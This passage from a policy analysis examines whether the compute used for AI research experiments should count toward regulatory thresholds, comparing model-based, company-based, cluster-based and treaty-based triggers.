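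An equal division needs only a list of models, but it raises C's total fivefold because of a sweep C barely used. If the company later trains a fourth model with the help of the same sweep, each share falls from 2 units to 1.5, and A's total drops to exactly 10, which no longer exceeds the threshold. If the company instead cancels C, A's total rises to 11.5. A's legal status would therefore depend on decisions about other products, possibly made long after A's release. The method would also give companies a reason to add small models to the list.

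Dividing by use follows the work more closely, but it requires judgement. A run that revealed a bad learning rate may have helped all three teams, so its compute would need splitting again. Another run may have taught them nothing, and would belong to no model. Only the company's researchers could make these decisions, and an outsider would have little evidence for challenging them.

Counting the full sweep toward every model avoids having to divide it among them and resembles the EU's treatment of reused weights. But the three models' totals then add up to 33 units, although the company used only 21. A developer would also have a reason to repeat small experiments for each model instead of sharing one large sweep.

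If the sweep is counted toward the company's total, nobody has to decide which model benefited from it. This also fits the evidence outsiders can get, because hardware records already combine experiments with final runs. A regulator with complete records could compare them directly with the declared 21 units. But that total does not identify any particular model, and a company with 42 models the size of C would reach it without training any model close to the threshold.

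## Whether rules should cover experiments, and other triggers

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for a final training run and 4.5 × 10^26 for experiments. The final run is 18% of the total, about the same share as in Olmo 3 and within the range estimated for companies. The experiments could be 450 runs of 10^24 FLOP, each a hundredth the size of the final run. Each would take 1,000 H100s about a month and use more compute than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

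The final run uses 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold and equal to the threshold in California and South Korea. None of the 450 experiments exceeds any threshold in force for frontier models. They do exceed 10^23 FLOP, which the EU treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the AI Act exempts research models that never reach the market. More than four fifths of this developer's R&D compute therefore triggers no duties.

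### The case for leaving experiments out

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). (Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues.) It describes the threshold as an initial filter that picks out, early and cheaply, the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models then help decide which safeguards each one needs. Such a filter has to track the capability of a single model. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, and compute used for a discarded ablation adds nothing to the model's weights.

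Two teams might release identical models after final runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the first without any experiments and the second after 10^25 FLOP of them. If experiments counted, only the second model would be above the EU threshold, although both would be equally capable.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which is even less than the EU counts. They argue that scaling laws are based on pre-training compute, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for anyone to keep measuring it. The first reason applies even more strongly to experiments, but the second does not, since experiments often take several times the compute of the final run. The second reason is also weaker now for post-training, which Erben and colleagues put at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1.

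Counting experiments would also treat developers unevenly. If all of a project's compute counted towards its model, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply to final runs of very different sizes. A team that used 60% of its compute for the final run, as with the early OLMo models, would reach the threshold with a final run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At Olmo 3's 17.8%, the final run would need only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 3.8% share of Moshi, the most novel design of the three, it would need only 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the first team's. These figures treat shares of GPU-hours as shares of FLOP.

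The number of models under the rules is already set to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. It warns that this growth could strain regulators and burden more developers. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and counting experiments would widen that group.

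Erben and colleagues also warn that thresholds push developers towards methods that use little compute, which may discourage research that needs a lot of compute now but would be valuable later. A developer just under the threshold could lower its count by skipping experiments. Some of those experiments would be worth running, since Kyutai's log for Moshi groups safety analyses with ablations.

### The case for counting them

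*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules which exclude discarded branches would let developers evade oversight of large parts of their development process. This objection is fairly weak against the EU rule, which counts an experiment once the final model uses its weights. A developer gains little by calling a run an experiment if it has to throw the result away. The objection is stronger for repeated runs that differ only in their random seeds, which the annex does not address.

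A better argument for covering experiments is that they can bring a model below a compute threshold without making it less capable. Suppose the 450 runs lead to a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability. A model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP now takes 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, and the compute used for the experiments does not count toward it.

Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient algorithms weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a level of risk. They expect the change to be gradual and recommend updating the threshold. That seems better than counting the research compute toward one model, because a new method benefits every later model that uses it, including other companies' models. For example, it would make little sense to add all the compute behind StepFun's published formula to the total for one StepFun model.

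But a regulator that wants to update the threshold needs to know how fast efficiency is improving. Erben and colleagues say that gathering this evidence by experiment is prohibitively expensive, and they raise the possibility of giving regulators dedicated resources for targeted ablations. Developers already have much of the evidence from their own experiments. Requiring developers to report the results would help regulators set the threshold without adding to any model's compute count.

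### A dispute about the proxy itself

Both cases depend on the assumption that training compute is useful for judging risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risk changes at a particular amount of compute, and whether bigger models are always better. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, other criteria alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

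Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that an imperfect proxy can still be a good first filter if regulators don't use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also concede that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

Hooker's critique strengthens the case for regulating something other than the model, but not the case for counting experiments towards a model's compute. If the compute used to train a model is a weak guide to its risk, compute that was never used to update its weights is an even weaker one.

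### How much progress depends on experiments

Some people worry more about a developer's capacity for research than about any one model. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a company with enough chips might improve its models very quickly, and outsiders would see only the releases. How much warning the compute it uses for experiments would give depends on how heavily progress relies on experiments and how large they have to be.

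*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference.

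They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. When the results are extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for splitting compute between parameters and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. The other improvements they included reduce it by a combined factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on size account for 88% of the total gain. However, the largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 352 figure depends on extending a fitted line far beyond the sizes they tested.

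This result supports arguments both for and against covering experiments. A method whose benefit appears only at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so developers need large experiments to find it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. But the benefit arrives only when someone trains a large model, and existing thresholds already count that training run.

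*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this second point into a formula. The conventional model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 50, and doubling A doubles it. The paper offers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Now capability is 5 × 5 = 25. Doubling A doesn't change it, because there is too little training compute to exploit the better algorithms, but doubling T raises it to 100. A threshold on final runs would then catch most of what matters, however much a developer experimented.

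The same paper suggests another reading of the evidence, in which developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If that reading is right, a limit on final runs might lead them to search for methods that suit smaller models, and past data would be a poor guide to what they would find.

Many useful experiments need little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett therefore doubts that compute caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, this count gives minor and major innovations equal weight.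 Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required also doubled every year.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more research labour, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a laboratory's compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, good researchers can get by with fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, extra researchers are held up by a lack of chips.

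They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring research compute directly gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. They then measured research compute by the number of informative experiments it could buy:

E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is training compute, and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be than the final run and still give a useful answer. For the invented developer, K_res / K_tra is 4.5. If runs a hundredth of the final size are informative, x is 100 and E is 450. If the next final run is ten times larger, the developer needs ten times the research compute to keep E at 450. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers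 cannot replace experiments at all.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the regression's constant term would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time would distort the results a great deal. At the Allen Institute, it went from about 0.7 to 4.6 between generations of Olmo models. The assumption affects the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of experiments per final run, which is what that estimate is supposed to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption "could be badly wrong".

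The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves the question open and covers only AI labour replacing human labour. Companies' behaviour gives some indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes experiments' large share of compute partly to the need to test whether algorithms work at scale, and adds that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which could copy from the frontier, did not avoid this cost. Companies probably wouldn't pay for so many experiments if good researchers could easily do without them. A large experiment budget is therefore worth a regulator's attention, but it is a fact about the company and is hard to express in the compute count for any one model.

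### Rules for companies

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules for frontier AI. It finds that the rules mostly require the same things of developers, such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans, but differ in what they govern. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

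Annual R&D spending is one way to identify such developers. It covers every type of job, including failed runs and unreleased models, without requiring shared sweeps to be divided among models. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the invented developer's final run costs about $140 million and all its R&D compute about $760 million. A $500 million trigger would apply to this developer only because it counts spending on experiments as well as the final run.

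The data would come from company accounts, which auditors already check at listed companies. But if compute rents fell by half, the same work would cost $380 million and fall outside the rule. The definition of R&D is also a problem, because the accounting term covers researchers' pay as well as compute.

A spending trigger would miss capable developers with small budgets. A trigger set at $500 million of R&D compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not Z.ai or MiniMax, which each spent less than half that. How much this matters depends on how close such companies can get to the frontier. Epoch AI doubts that they can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but guesses that training on the outputs of leading models makes the gap several times smaller.

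Revenue is a worse measure of experiments. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Because developers must meet both conditions, the revenue test exempts smaller companies without extending the law to any experiments. A laboratory funded by investors, with no sales, could run thousands of large experiments and still fall below the revenue threshold.

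Legislators may still choose a different basis. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, reports that three states have frontier safety statutes and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law.

### Rules for clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used two kinds of compute threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if the network was faster than 100 gigabits per second. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the cluster requirement applied to single data centers.

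Heim and Koessler class the cluster rule as a different type of threshold because it applies to owning the machines. It covers experiments, final runs and serving users. Applying it requires only the number of chips, their peak speed and the speed of the network, not the chips' utilisation.

If the invented developer owned 100,000 H100s in one place, its cluster would be very close to the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the 450 experiments would take about 130 days there and the final run 29. A slightly larger cluster would have to be in the government's records before any of these runs began, but the records would not include what the machines did.

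Experiments are also easy to spread across sites. The 450 runs do not need fast links to one another, so the developer could run them at ten sites with 10,000 H100s each, which would put each site at a tenth of the limit. Splitting the final run between sites is much harder. A cluster rule therefore works better for finding sites that could host a large final run than for finding experiments.

Ansari regards the order, which the government revoked in January 2025, as a precedent showing that compute reporting was workable for administrators, although no one had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists usage reports from data centers as a possible next step for domestic rules. If such reports separated experiments from other work, they could supply what the cluster rule lacked,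 though outsiders would struggle to check the division.

### Limits in proposed treaties

Some researchers have drafted international agreements that would ban the largest training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

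| Limit | Al Ramiah | Scher | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, banned above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Post-training compute, banned above | None | 10^23 FLOP | None | None |
| Processing speed, banned above | None | None | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Training compute, regulated above | None | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
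| Processing speed, regulated above | None | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

"Regulated" means monitored in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, and licensed in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, and they set no FLOP threshold for such changes.

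The invented developer's final run would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. Its experiments use 10^24 FLOP each, which is below the only limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues set. Scher and colleagues' proposal is the only one of the four whose limits on training compute would cover experiments of that size. The experiments are exactly at its threshold for a ban and a hundred times above the level where monitoring starts.

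Even a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would miss many sweeps, and none of Llama 3's scaling experiments exceeded it. The limits on hardware cover the experiments that such a threshold misses. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so monitoring every cluster of at least that size would cover nearly all serious experiments, however much compute each one used.

A cap on computing speed would slow both the final run and the experiments. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s, would need 289 days for the final run and more than three and a half years for the experiments. If the cap applied to each cluster rather than each owner, the developer could again divide the experiments among ten clusters and finish them in 130 days. The final run would still take 289 days unless the developer found a way to train across several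 clusters. To slow experiments as much as final runs, a treaty would have to cap the total capacity of each company or country.

Lower compute limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, finding hidden machines is the first treaty task to become impossible. They add that algorithmic progress forces the limits down, because dangerous capabilities come to need less compute. Experiments are one source of that progress. A treaty that banned large final runs but allowed experiments would therefore have to keep lowering its limits. This gives its drafters a stronger reason to restrict experiments than the drafters of a notification rule have.

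The table sets the triggers side by side.

| Trigger | Jobs it covers | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's training compute, as in the EU and California | The final run and some work that feeds into it | The developer's FLOP estimate | Experiments whose weights the developer discards |
| The same, with experiments added | All R&D jobs, once someone assigns them to models | Records of every job and a rule for shared sweeps | Methods learned from other companies' experiments |
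| R&D spending | All R&D jobs together | Accounts with a common definition of R&D | Capable developers with small budgets |
| Revenue | None directly | Accounts | Research companies with few sales |
| Cluster capacity, as in Executive Order 14110 | Every job on a large cluster, including serving users | Chip numbers, peak speed and network speed | Experiments spread over smaller sites |
| Treaty limits on training compute | Final runs and, under the lowest limits, large experiments | Records of each run above the limit | Small sweeps |
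| Treaty limits on processing speed | Every job on the covered machines | A register of chips, with inspections | Hidden machines |
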